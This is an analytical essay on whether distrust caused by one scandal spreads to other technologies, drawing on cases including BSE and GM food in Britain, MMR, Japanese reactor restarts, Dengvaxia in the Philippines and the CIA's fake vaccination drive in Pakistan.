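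Acceptance seems to have grown over that decade, but it is uncertain by how much, because the exit poll and the 2025 survey asked different questions of different groups. The 2026 election was not a referendum on the reactor either. Jiji Press' *Hanazumi Wins 3rd Term as Niigata Governor* says that Hanazumi campaigned on his record in office, including administrative reform and World Heritage status for a local gold mine, and turnout was only 47.4%. The survey does show that 14 years after Fukushima most residents still did not want to rely on TEPCO. If more of them had come to accept the plant, a greater need for electricity is at least as likely a reason as restored trust.

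By October 2026, Japan had restarted 15 reactors since the 2011 disaster, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The following month, TEPCO postponed the restart of its second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem, according to Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026). Chubu Electric Power was by then in much deeper trouble. It had selected favourable earthquake data for the safety screening of two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, and on 26 November it announced penalties for seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

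After Hamaoka, distrust could reasonably spread from one company to others. People in Niigata had no reason to think that Chubu Electric's conduct made TEPCO's reactors more dangerous. But they had been asked to rely on a regulator's screening, and they now knew that an operator could try to mislead the regulator by choosing which data to submit.

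## Mad cow disease and the reception of genetically modified food

The Hamaoka scandal gave people some reason to doubt other Japanese reactors, because the same regulator had screened them. Beef and genetically modified (GM) crops have much less in common, since different companies produce them and any dangers they pose are of different kinds. But according to a popular account of Britain in the 1990s, the public refused to believe official assurances about GM food because ministers had insisted that beef was safe and people had then died from eating it.

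### Ten years of assurances about beef

In 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers soon called mad cow disease. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In February 1989 a government working party judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Later that year the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and certain other organs from human food, in case they carried the infection.

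Ministers repeated the judgement far more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of press photographers. In 1994 the Welsh Secretary, John Redwood, told Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children", including hospital patients.

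An MP read Redwood's words back to the government on 20 March 1996 (Hansard, 1996). That afternoon the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, had told the House of Commons about ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. There was still no proof that beef could transmit BSE to people, but the government's expert committee thought exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban was the most likely explanation for these cases.

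Dorrell then added that the committee thought the risk from eating beef was now likely to be extremely small, and that the chief medical officer would go on eating it. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, replied that public confidence was "hanging by a thread" and asked whether the chief medical officer would feed beef to his young grandchildren. Schools in many places had already stopped serving beef. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

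A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its findings in October 2000. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The inquiry found that officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips also rejected the suspicion that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. But he called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and concluded that BSE had damaged public confidence in official statements about risk.

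According to Phillips, officials thought beef was safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the banned organs. Some official assurances left out this condition, and the BSE Inquiry found that they gave the impression that BSE could not pass to humans at all. The government also did not tell the people who enforced the ban that human lives might depend on it. Many of those involved believed that BSE did not threaten people and were less rigorous as a result. The assurances may therefore have weakened the precautions that were supposed to make beef safe.

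If Phillips was right, most officials had been honest but wrong, although the public felt betrayed when the truth came out, as if officials had lied. Even so, the mistake gave people as much reason to discount the next assurance as a lie would have.

### GM food, from tomato purée to "GM Nation?"

British shoppers bought GM food at first. In February 1996, a month before Dorrell's announcement, Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and better value than ordinary purée. By early 1999 the two chains had sold about 1.8 million tins, nearly all after the public learned of the probable link between beef and human disease.

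GM soya arrived from the United States late in 1996, mixed with ordinary beans. Because so many processed foods contain soya, shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM ingredients. They also gained no obvious benefit, since Monsanto, an American company, had designed the GM beans to survive its own weedkiller, a trait useful mainly to farmers.

In June 1998 Monsanto launched a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. The advertisements invited readers to hear all sides and gave contact details for critics such as Greenpeace. This looked candid, but Monsanto risked little because the critics were already well known. The Advertising Standards Authority later upheld several complaints against the campaign. In a memo that autumn, which leaked to Greenpeace, Monsanto's pollster Stanley Greenberg told the company that British support for GM food had fallen throughout the year and had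 not yet reached its lowest point.

The advertising did not rescue public support, but the polling can't show whether it did any harm. Prince Charles attacked GM food in a newspaper article that same June. More damaging criticism came in August, when Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the publicly funded Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats in his laboratory had suffered stunted growth and weakened immunity after eating GM potatoes. He added that he would not eat such food himself.

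Within days the institute suspended Pusztai and stopped him from speaking to the press. It later said he had released unreliable results. The following February a group of scientists defended him, which set off weeks of heavy coverage. The Royal Society then reviewed his experiments and found serious flaws in their design and analysis, although *The Lancet* later published some of the results.

Listeners had good reason to take Pusztai seriously. He worked on GM crops himself and lost his post after speaking out, so his warning seemed to go against his own interests. To people who remembered BSE, his suspension also looked like another attempt to prevent alarm. Neither consideration made his experiments more reliable, since a scientist can give up a career for a sincere belief and still have misread the data.

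While the press argued about Pusztai, Tony Blair made it known that he was happy to eat GM food, much as Gummer had vouched for beef. The supermarkets were not persuaded. Iceland had already removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and by the end of 1999 the other large chains had done the same or promised to.

In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops. According to The Independent, the debate included 675 public meetings and drew 36,557 feedback forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) reports that 54% of participants never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2% would happily eat GM food. But anyone could attend a meeting or return a form, and people with strong opinions had the most reason to do so.

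A survey immediately after the debate gave a more reliable picture. It found a public that was doubtful and often undecided, but much less hostile than the people who had filled in the forms. The polling company MORI interviewed 1,363 people at home for the University of East Anglia. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Although 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

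In the same survey, 79% agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food, and 6% disagreed (Pidgeon, 2004). The government had set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, largely in response to BSE, to separate responsibility for food safety from the ministry that promoted farming. Three years later, many people either did not know about the agency or did not think it independent enough.

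In 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, decided that the conditions made it uneconomic and withdrew it. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998, a few months before Pusztai's broadcast, the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. At a press conference about the paper, Wakefield questioned the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), which he suspected was linked to autism. Later studies of very large numbers of children found no such link. In 2010, the journal retracted the paper and the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register for serious misconduct.

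The health department's assurances about MMR were true, but many parents doubted them. Journalists and campaigners often gave BSE as a reason not to believe the government. In December 2001 Blair refused to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. He cited his family's privacy, but after Gummer's beefburger people could easily take the refusal as a bad sign.

The effect on vaccination was large enough to be dangerous, though much smaller than the rejection of GM food. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04 and did not fully recover until 2012–13.

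Over the same years, about 94% of two-year-olds were vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The same health department recommended these vaccines and the same clinics gave them. If parents had stopped believing the government about vaccines in general, uptake of these should have fallen too. Most doubtful parents seem to have rejected one claim about one product, and some paid private clinics for a separate measles vaccine.

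MMR uptake hardly changed in the year after the BSE announcement and fell clearly only after Wakefield's paper. Similarly, the labelled GM purée sold well until critics gave people specific reasons to worry.

### Whether the distrust carried over

Part of the explanation may be that distrust can stop an assurance from working without creating fear. Suppose a shopper thinks officials would call 95% of safe foods safe, but would also call 30% of dangerous foods safe. After BSE, the shopper raises the second estimate to 80%. If the shopper sees only a 2% chance that GM food is dangerous, an official assurance would lower that chance to 0.6% before BSE and 1.7% after it, a difference that would change hardly anyone's shopping.

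Suppose Pusztai's broadcast has raised the shopper's estimate to 20%. By the same arithmetic as for the AI tester, the assurance lowers it to 7.3% if the shopper trusts officials as much as before BSE, but only to 17.4% if that trust has fallen. The same loss of trust matters much more once the shopper has a fear for officials to calm. On this reasoning, BSE left the government unable to answer later warnings about GM food and MMR, though it did not make either seem dangerous.

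The best direct evidence for spillover comes from what people said at the time. *Uncertain World* (1997), a Lancaster University study, used discussion groups held soon after the BSE announcement, when GM food was still little known. Participants brought up BSE themselves as a reason for doubting official promises about GM food. The government's chief scientist, Robert May, later called the study "remarkably prescient", according to Adams. But people can cite BSE to justify a dislike of GM food they would have had anyway.

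They may also have concluded from BSE that industrial farming produces dangers nobody foresees. The disease had become an epidemic because farmers fed animal remains to cattle, a practice that hardly anyone had questioned for decades. Someone who drew this conclusion would have been wary of GM crops even if every official had been candid. The 85% who thought too little was known about the health effects may have had this kind of doubt, which is closer to Sjöberg's point about unknown effects than to distrust of a messenger.

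General distrust of government also poorly explains why people were hostile to GM food in particular. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* reports a 2002 survey in which about a third of people in Britain trusted the government to tell the truth about GM food. Nearly the same shares trusted it on climate change (32%) and radioactive waste (35%). BSE might have lowered trust on all three, but Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes a wider shift from deference towards scepticism about official experts, which would have lowered trust even without BSE.

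Distrust did not always lead to rejection. In a summary of research for an official advisory body on biotechnology, Mason (2003) says that the public trusted neither the government nor the industry on GM crops but was not fundamentally opposed to the technology. Other explanations are needed for why people in Britain ate so little GM food.

Another explanation is that the later products had no benefit for shoppers. People bought the purée when it was cheap, but soya that reduced weeding for American farmers gave them no reason to accept even a small risk. This explains the change between 1996 and 1999 at least as well as distrust does. However, purée sales also collapsed as the controversy grew, even though the tins were still good value, so visible benefits could not protect a product for long.

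Many people also had a moral objection. In the 2003 debate, 84% of those who returned a form thought that GM crops would interfere unacceptably with nature. Mallinson (2018), in *Why Rational Argument Fails*, found that people who believed in the sanctity of food were less accepting of GM food, regardless of how they weighed its risks and benefits. A person who thinks it wrong to move genes between species can therefore refuse GM food even if they accept that it is safe.

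Supermarkets then magnified the opposition. A chain gained little from selling GM ingredients and risked losing customers to competitors if it kept them, so it was sensible for managers to remove them even if most shoppers were indifferent. Campaign groups understood this and pressured the supermarkets, which were easier to influence than the government. Once the chains had acted, the absence of GM food from their shelves made it seem that almost everyone had rejected it, although MORI found only 36% opposed.

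The United States supports the spillover account less than it appears to, because Americans bought large quantities of GM food without necessarily believing it was safe. The country did not find a case of BSE until December 2003, its food regulators were more trusted than Britain's, and by 1999 about half of its soya was GM. But American companies did not have to label GM ingredients, so most people ate them without deciding to. In 2018 about half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that GM foods were worse for health than other foods.

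Comparisons within Europe give less support to the spillover account. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. Austria did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001. Austrians had heard about British beef, but their own ministers had not misled them about it. Spanish farmers began growing GM maize in 1998 and continued after BSE appeared in Spain. Evidently, strong opposition to GM crops could arise without a national BSE scandal, and such a scandal was not enough to stop farmers from growing them.

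BSE therefore probably made official assurances less effective in Britain, while other factors determined which products people feared and whether they could buy them. Measuring how much the loss of trust contributed would require surveys that followed the same people from before March 1996.

### Does trust produce acceptance, or acceptance trust?

Most research on the question compares people at a single time. It regularly finds that those who trust the regulators of GM food see less risk in it and accept it more. In *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides*, Rinaldi, Mat Jalaluddin and colleagues (2025) use the term "causal chain model" for the view that trust lowers perceived risk and lower perceived risk leads to acceptance. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) argued in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies* that the order could be reversed.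 In this associationist view, whether people already like a technology may shape what they think of those who manage it.

The two models predict different *partial correlations*. A partial correlation is the link that remains between two things after a researcher has held a third constant. If *r* is a correlation and the subscripts T, R and A stand for trust, perceived risk and acceptance, then the link between trust and acceptance at a constant level of perceived risk is:

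(r_TA − r_TR × r_RA) ÷ √((1 − r_TR²) × (1 − r_RA²))

If trust works only by lowering perceived risk, trust and acceptance should be unrelated among people who see the same risk. If instead a general attitude of acceptance shapes both trust and perceived risk, those two should be unrelated among people who are equally accepting. The table gives invented figures that fit each model exactly.

| Correlation between | Causal chain | Associationist view |
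|---|---|---|
| Trust and perceived risk | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Perceived risk and acceptance | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Trust and acceptance | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Trust and acceptance, at constant perceived risk | 0 | 0.42 |
| Trust and perceived risk, at constant acceptance | −0.24 | 0 |

A survey that reported only the link between trust and perceived risk would find −0.30 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

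Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the models using three sets of data on British opinion of GM food. They concluded that trust expressed people's acceptance of the food rather than causing it. People's general feeling about GM food, good or bad, accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability. In their view, people who answer separate questions on these subjects are largely reporting that same feeling.

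This is good evidence against the simple chain in which trust works only through perceived risk, but weaker evidence that trust has no effect. Suppose trust makes people accept GM food directly, and acceptance then makes them see less risk. The link between trust and perceived risk would again disappear among people who accept GM food equally, as the associationist view predicts. Partial correlations cannot distinguish these cases because they do not show which change came first.

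Later surveys often assume the direction of causation between trust and attitudes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, questioned 1,091 adults across China and fitted their answers to a causal model. People with more trust in GM companies saw less risk, and people with more trust in public bodies saw more benefit. Trust in companies had no significant direct link to perceived benefit, nor did trust in public bodies to perceived risk. These distinctions are useful, but Hu and colleagues chose the direction of causation in the model before they analysed the data.

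Which model is right matters most to someone who wants to raise trust. If the causal chain is right, greater trust in a regulator would make GM food seem less risky and so more acceptable. If the associationist view is right, the regulator would first have to overcome people's dislike of GM food, and a campaign about its own integrity would barely change acceptance. In that case, a cheaper or healthier GM product might raise trust in the regulator more than any statement the regulator made about itself.

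Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, tested whether the messenger matters by changing the stated source of a message while keeping the message the same. They gave 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organization or a government source. The information had little effect on attitudes, and people's opinion of its source contributed very little to any change. Instead, people's attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

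This result favours the associationist view more strongly than the surveys do. But changing the named source of a leaflet is a small change compared with learning that ministers were wrong about the safety of beef. By the time of the experiment, years of controversy had also given many Europeans firm opinions about genetically modified food. Poortinga and Pidgeon's earlier work on the asymmetry principle suggests that undecided people would have been easier to sway.

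Rinaldi and colleagues also describe a model that combines the two views. People's attitudes affect whether they think regulators share their values, which affects trust and, in turn, acceptance. Under this model, better regulators could still win some people over but would have trouble persuading those who object to GM food in principle. Siegrist, whose earlier work did much to establish the causal chain model, concedes in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) that surveys give limited information about causes, and calls for more experiments on whether trust is a consequence of attitudes.

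The dispute also affects how to interpret the British case. If people distrusted the government because they disliked GM food, the low trust that MORI measured in 2002 is no evidence that BSE caused the dislike. The beef announcement is a better test because it lowered trust for a reason unrelated to GM food. If that loss of trust made people less willing to accept GM food, acceptance should have fallen soon afterwards, but the purée went on selling for two years.

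### Nanotechnology, the controversy that did not come

In the early 2000s many people expected nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of individual molecules, to become as controversial as GM food. It was new and hard to understand, large companies were investing in it, and Prince Charles had expressed concern. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks early, partly to avoid a similar controversy. Capon, Gillespie and colleagues still cited both BSE and GM crops in *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (2015) as warnings of what could happen when policymakers misjudge the public.

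Nanotechnology drew some protests, especially in France, but no consumer revolt. Nanomaterials went into sunscreens, clothing and electronics with little public attention. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The accident might have discredited the whole field, but interest soon faded, partly because the spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles.

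People were calm about nanotechnology even though many thought it carried risks. Capon and colleagues surveyed 1,355 members of the Australian public by telephone in 2013, and 84.8% of those who gave an opinion agreed that manufactured nanomaterials in food were a risk. Respondents with more trust in scientists and health officials generally saw less risk. The conditions for a controversy seem to have been present, including widespread worry and limited trust, but no campaign or scandal started one.

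The answers also varied greatly with the product. Only 39.6% thought nanomaterials were a risk in tennis racquets and computers, less than half the figure for food. The same people answered both questions, so differences in trust in scientists, politicians and the health department cannot explain the gap. It would make sense if people care most about what enters their bodies.

Nanotechnology shows that spillover is not automatic, even to a technology that experts have singled out as vulnerable. The reasons nanotechnology escaped are less clear. Early public consultation may have helped, as may the lack of an unpopular company like Monsanto, the absence of labels on most products, and the fact that hardly anyone holds products such as tennis racquets sacred.

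### Gene-edited crops in 2026

European legislators are now testing whether the public will treat newer, gene-edited crops differently. Gene editing usually changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, and ordinary breeding could sometimes have produced the same result. The European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in 2018 that gene-edited crops fell under the EU's strict GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law to relax those rules for gene-edited crops.

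Under that agreement, plants with a limited number of edits count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from most of the GM rules. The seed must be labelled, but the food need not be. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers, the trait engineered into the Monsanto soya that entered British food, do not qualify. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so gene-edited crops in the EU remained under the old rules in 2026.

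England acted sooner, and since November 2025 developers there have been able to apply to market gene-edited plants under a simpler system. The Food Standards Agency, founded after the BSE crisis, assesses those meant for food and keeps a public register, but shops do not have to label these foods.

European opinion is far from settled and leaves room for a different reception. In a 2010 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, 55% supported apples with a gene added from another apple, but only 33% supported apples with a gene from another species. The same authorities would regulate both, so the difference again comes from the product and not from trust. In 2019, only about a fifth of Europeans had heard of gene editing in food, and 27% named GM ingredients as a concern.

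Many people may therefore form their first opinion of gene-edited food after it goes on sale. The British shoppers who bought GM tomato purée in 1996 knew it was genetically modified because the tin was labelled. If gene-edited food has no label, nobody can tell from sales whether shoppers have accepted it or have not noticed it.

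## Two vaccine scandals and the uptake of other vaccines

Distrust is easier to study through vaccination than through sales of GM food, which are a poor measure because shoppers had many reasons to refuse it and often could not tell what they were buying. Parents usually know when a nurse vaccinates their child, and health services count the doses. After vaccine scandals in the Philippines and Pakistan in the 2010s, researchers could look at whether parents had their children given other vaccines, as well as what people said about those vaccines.

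### What Sanofi announced about Dengvaxia

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The virus has four types, and people are most likely to become severely ill when they catch a second type. In April 2016 the Philippine Department of Health began giving Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue.

On 29 November 2017 Sanofi, the vaccine's French maker, announced that a new analysis of its trials showed Dengvaxia gave lasting protection to people who had already had dengue (Sanofi, 2017). But people who had never had dengue could be more likely to become severely ill if they caught it after vaccination, so the company asked regulators to stop recommending the vaccine for them. By then more than 830,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose. The Philippine government suspended the programme within days.

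The likely explanation is that the vaccine acts like a first infection. A child who has already had dengue gains protection, but a child who has not may react to a first real infection as if it were the more dangerous second one. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) estimated the effects from Sanofi's trial data in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assuming that 15% of the vaccinated Filipino children had never had dengue. The table sets the five-year risk of severe dengue at 1 for an unvaccinated child who has never been infected, and the averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

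| Children | Share of those vaccinated | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected before | 15% | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Infected before | 85% | 2.76 | 0.44 |
| All | 100% | 2.50 | 0.72 |

On these figures the vaccine prevented about ten severe cases for each one it caused. It also raised the risk for about 125,000 children. Sanofi estimated the increase at 0.2% per child over five years. All these estimates are rough, partly because most of the Filipino children, unlike those in the trials, had not received all three doses.

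The benefit to the whole group was little comfort to parents who did not know whether their own child had ever had dengue. Flasche and colleagues expected the vaccine to cause about 28% of the severe cases among vaccinated children, but their method could not identify which ones. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for all the severe cases. Dow Jones Newswires also confused who was at risk. Its *Correction to Philippines Suspends Dengue Drug Article* (2017) fixes an earlier story that warned people who had been infected, rather than those who had not, to avoid the vaccine.

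Sanofi's delay was partly excusable, because it had taken blood before vaccination from only some trial participants and needed a new test to work out which of the others had already had dengue. But there was an earlier warning in the trials. Vaccinated children aged two to five had been hospitalized with dengue more often than unvaccinated children of the same age, although the difference could have been due to chance. The dengue researchers Scott Halstead and Philip Russell predicted the restriction almost two years before Sanofi announced it, according to CIDRAP's *Sanofi restricts dengue vaccine but downplays antibody enhancement*. Parents could reasonably ask why officials had gone ahead with vaccination.

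### Opinion and measles vaccination in the Philippines

In 2018, Heidi Larson and two colleagues surveyed 1,500 Filipinos about vaccines in general and compared the answers with those from a 2015 survey. *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, from Larson's university, LSHTM, reports that the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%. Strong agreement that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and that they are effective from 82% to 22%.

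These changes are very large, but many Filipinos had moved from strong to weaker agreement that vaccines are safe, so the changes do not mean that four in five had come to think vaccines unsafe. VOA, the American broadcaster, made roughly this mistake when it reported that only one in five people now believed vaccines were safe. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* quotes the World Health Organization's representative in the country, who said that support for vaccines had fallen from nearly 100% to between 60% and 80%.

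Larson described Sanofi's announcement as a spark that landed on existing political tensions. Politicians used the announcement to attack the previous government, which had bought the vaccine, while other countries simply changed their guidelines and labels. The survey therefore measured the combined effect of the announcement and the political fight.

It is much less clear that parents stopped vaccinating their children. *Philippines* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency (UNICEF), gives two sets of coverage figures for the first dose of measles vaccine. The health service calculated its figures by dividing the doses it recorded by the number of children it thought were due one. WHO and UNICEF make a separate estimate, which for these years relies on household surveys.

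| First measles dose | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the health service | 79% | 75% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Estimated by WHO and UNICEF | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 83% |

The reported figure fell by 12 percentage points between 2015 and 2018, but nine of those points were lost by the end of 2017. Sanofi made its announcement only a month before the end of that year, so the scandal can have caused little of that nine-point fall. The WHO and UNICEF estimates show no fall, but the agencies had no survey results for 2017 or 2018 and estimated those years from the ones on either side, so their figures would not show a brief drop in 2018.

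The apparent recovery in 2019 is doubtful too. The health service cut its count of children due for vaccination by 29% that year. If coverage rose from 67% to 75% while the count shrank by 29%, the number of doses fell by about a fifth (0.75 × 0.71 ÷ 0.67 = 0.79). Vaccine shortages also lasted six months in 2019, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in doses was due to parents refusing.

The programme had been short of vaccines for years. PIDS's *Fact Friday on the effect of vaccine stockouts*, from a Philippine government research institute, says that coverage fell to almost 65% in 2014, mainly because vaccines ran out. Measles had also surged in 2013 and 2014, before Dengvaxia was on sale, and travellers had carried it from the Philippines to Australia and South Korea. WHO and UNICEF say the low reported coverage for 2017 and 2018 may reflect doubts raised by the dengue vaccine, but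 they also cite the difficulty of reaching remote areas.

On 6 February 2019 the Department of Health declared a measles outbreak. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers in Cavite Province, attributes outbreaks of measles and polio to a sharp fall in vaccination after the scandal. The coverage figures do not support an explanation this simple. Preventing measles outbreaks takes about 95% coverage, and even a steady 80% leaves a fifth of each year's infants without a first dose. After five years, the number of unprotected children would equal a full year's births, minus any who had been vaccinated in a catch-up campaign or had already caught measles.

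Some of these children had parents who trusted vaccines. GMA News' *A Crisis of Trust* describes one such mother, in a crowded part of Manila, who had been too busy at work to take her baby to be vaccinated. When she did take him, the clinic postponed the dose because he had the flu. He fell ill shortly afterwards and never recovered.

The scandal probably put some parents off other vaccines, and both interviews and surveys record such fears. But the evidence is much stronger for a large change in opinion than for a large change in vaccination.

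### The false vaccination drive in Pakistan

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers to vaccinate children against hepatitis B. Neither these workers nor Pakistan's health authorities knew the real purpose.

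The team began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and moved a few weeks later to the wealthy suburb around the compound. It remains unclear whether the team obtained the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the vaccination operation on 11 July.

As far as anyone knows, the vaccines were real and safe. But the Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist armed group, had long claimed that vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. After the disclosure it also accused vaccinators of being spies, and a religious edict in June 2012 cited Afridi as proof. Although the disclosure didn't support the sterilisation claim, it showed that officials could wrongly deny a conspiracy involving vaccinators, which made the Taliban's other accusations easier to believe.

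### Comparing districts and birth dates

In *In Vaccines We Trust?*, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) estimated the disclosure's effect using its known date and the large differences between districts in how receptive they were to the Taliban. They took the vaccination records of children born between January 2010 and July 2012 from a national household survey, and counted a dose only if the interviewer had seen it recorded on a vaccination card.

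Most children who receive polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth, so the parents of a child born in 2010 had usually decided on the vaccine before the story broke, while the parents of a child born in late 2011 decided afterwards. The researchers measured sympathy with the Taliban by each district's vote in 2008 for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the group.

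Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in two kinds of district:

effect = (later − earlier coverage where Islamist support was high) − (later − earlier coverage where it was low)

Suppose, using invented figures, that coverage fell from 50% to 40% in districts with high support and from 60% to 58% in those with low support. The estimated effect would be a fall of 8 percentage points, the 10-point fall minus the 2-point fall. This subtraction removes any permanent difference between the districts and anything that changed equally across the country. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann applied the same reasoning to all the districts at once, using the exact vote shares.

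| First dose | Average share of children with a recorded dose | Fall for each standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

The gap was larger between districts at the extremes. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. None of these three vaccines had been part of the CIA's operation.

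This effect can be causal only if vaccination rates were following the same trend in both kinds of district before July 2011. They appear to have been, since the trend among children born too early to be affected did not vary consistently with Islamist support. The gap opened among children whose parents were deciding whether to vaccinate them when the story broke. It remained after the researchers accounted for local economic conditions, armed conflict, mothers' education and access to health care.

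Militants killed many health workers in a campaign that began in July 2012, and a shortage of vaccinators could have produced a similar pattern. But nearly all the children in the main comparison were born before the campaign began, and the survey did not cover the tribal areas where the violence was worst. Official records also show that vaccination drives had not become less frequent in districts with high Islamist support. Parents in these districts became less likely to take sick children to formally trained doctors, another sign that they had lost trust in medicine.

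The sterilisation rumour also affected uptake. It mostly concerned girls, and girls' coverage fell by about 3 points more than boys' for both the polio vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. If parents had feared only that vaccinators were spies, they would have had little reason to treat sons and daughters differently.

The effect of the news story is hard to separate from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people followed or trusted mainstream news, which suggests that the propaganda mattered more than the story itself. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it relies on a 2013 survey of news habits, which the scandal may already have changed.

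The method also cannot measure the total effect on Pakistan, because it would miss any loss of trust that was equal everywhere. Such a loss probably had little effect on vaccination, since in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children's coverage at each age was much the same before and after the disclosure. The disclosure therefore did most harm where people were already inclined to believe the accusers, much as prior attitudes shaped reactions to news about GM food.

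Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district per year after the disclosure, almost as many as the average of 0.89. This result is less certain because it rests on only four years of data, including 2014, and attacks on vaccinators could have contributed to the increase by then.

### What the vaccines had in common

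Sanofi disclosed a real danger in its vaccine too late for many children, whereas the CIA misused a safe vaccine. In both countries, suspicion spread to vaccines that were not involved. Parents could in principle have relied on the measles vaccine's decades of safe use, whatever they thought of the officials. But parents cannot easily see a vaccine working, because a child it protected from measles looks the same as one who was never exposed to the virus.

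The Philippine Department of Health introduced Dengvaxia in schools, and it also runs the programme that delivers routine childhood vaccines down to village level. A parent who concluded that the department had been careless with Dengvaxia had some reason to worry about its judgement on other vaccines, though much less reason with old vaccines than with new ones.

Pakistan's ministry had been deceived too, so its part in routine vaccination gave parents no good reason for distrust. The vaccinator who came to the door was what connected the scandal to other vaccines there. Someone who feared informers had an understandable reason to avoid such visits, even though the drops were harmless. In both countries, the products also shared the name "vaccine", and the available studies cannot separate distrust of the word from distrust of the people.

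However, distrust of one vaccine does not always spread to others delivered by the same ministry and health workers. In England, doubts about MMR hardly affected uptake of other childhood vaccines from the same clinics. This may be because critics of MMR mostly objected to a single product, whereas the Taliban attacked vaccinators as a group and Filipino politicians attacked the government that had run the dengue programme. Three cases cannot prove this explanation, but it fits the evidence from Pakistan that vaccination fell most where the propaganda was most likely to reach people and be believed.

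### How far vaccination recovered

In Pakistan the effect began to fade within about a year. Children born after mid-2012 were less affected than those born just after the disclosure. By then, vaccination teams had begun to involve religious leaders, and vaccinators carried religious texts and videos on their phones to show hesitant parents. These efforts may have helped, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann did not test whether they did.

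National coverage has since risen well above its earlier level. WHO and UNICEF (2026) estimate that the share of infants who received a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 80% in 2014 to 93% in 2025. The share who received a third dose rose from 69% to 86%, just below 2024's record of 87%. Pakistan still had 31 cases of paralytic polio in 2025, according to WHO. National averages don't show whether the districts that once lagged have caught up.

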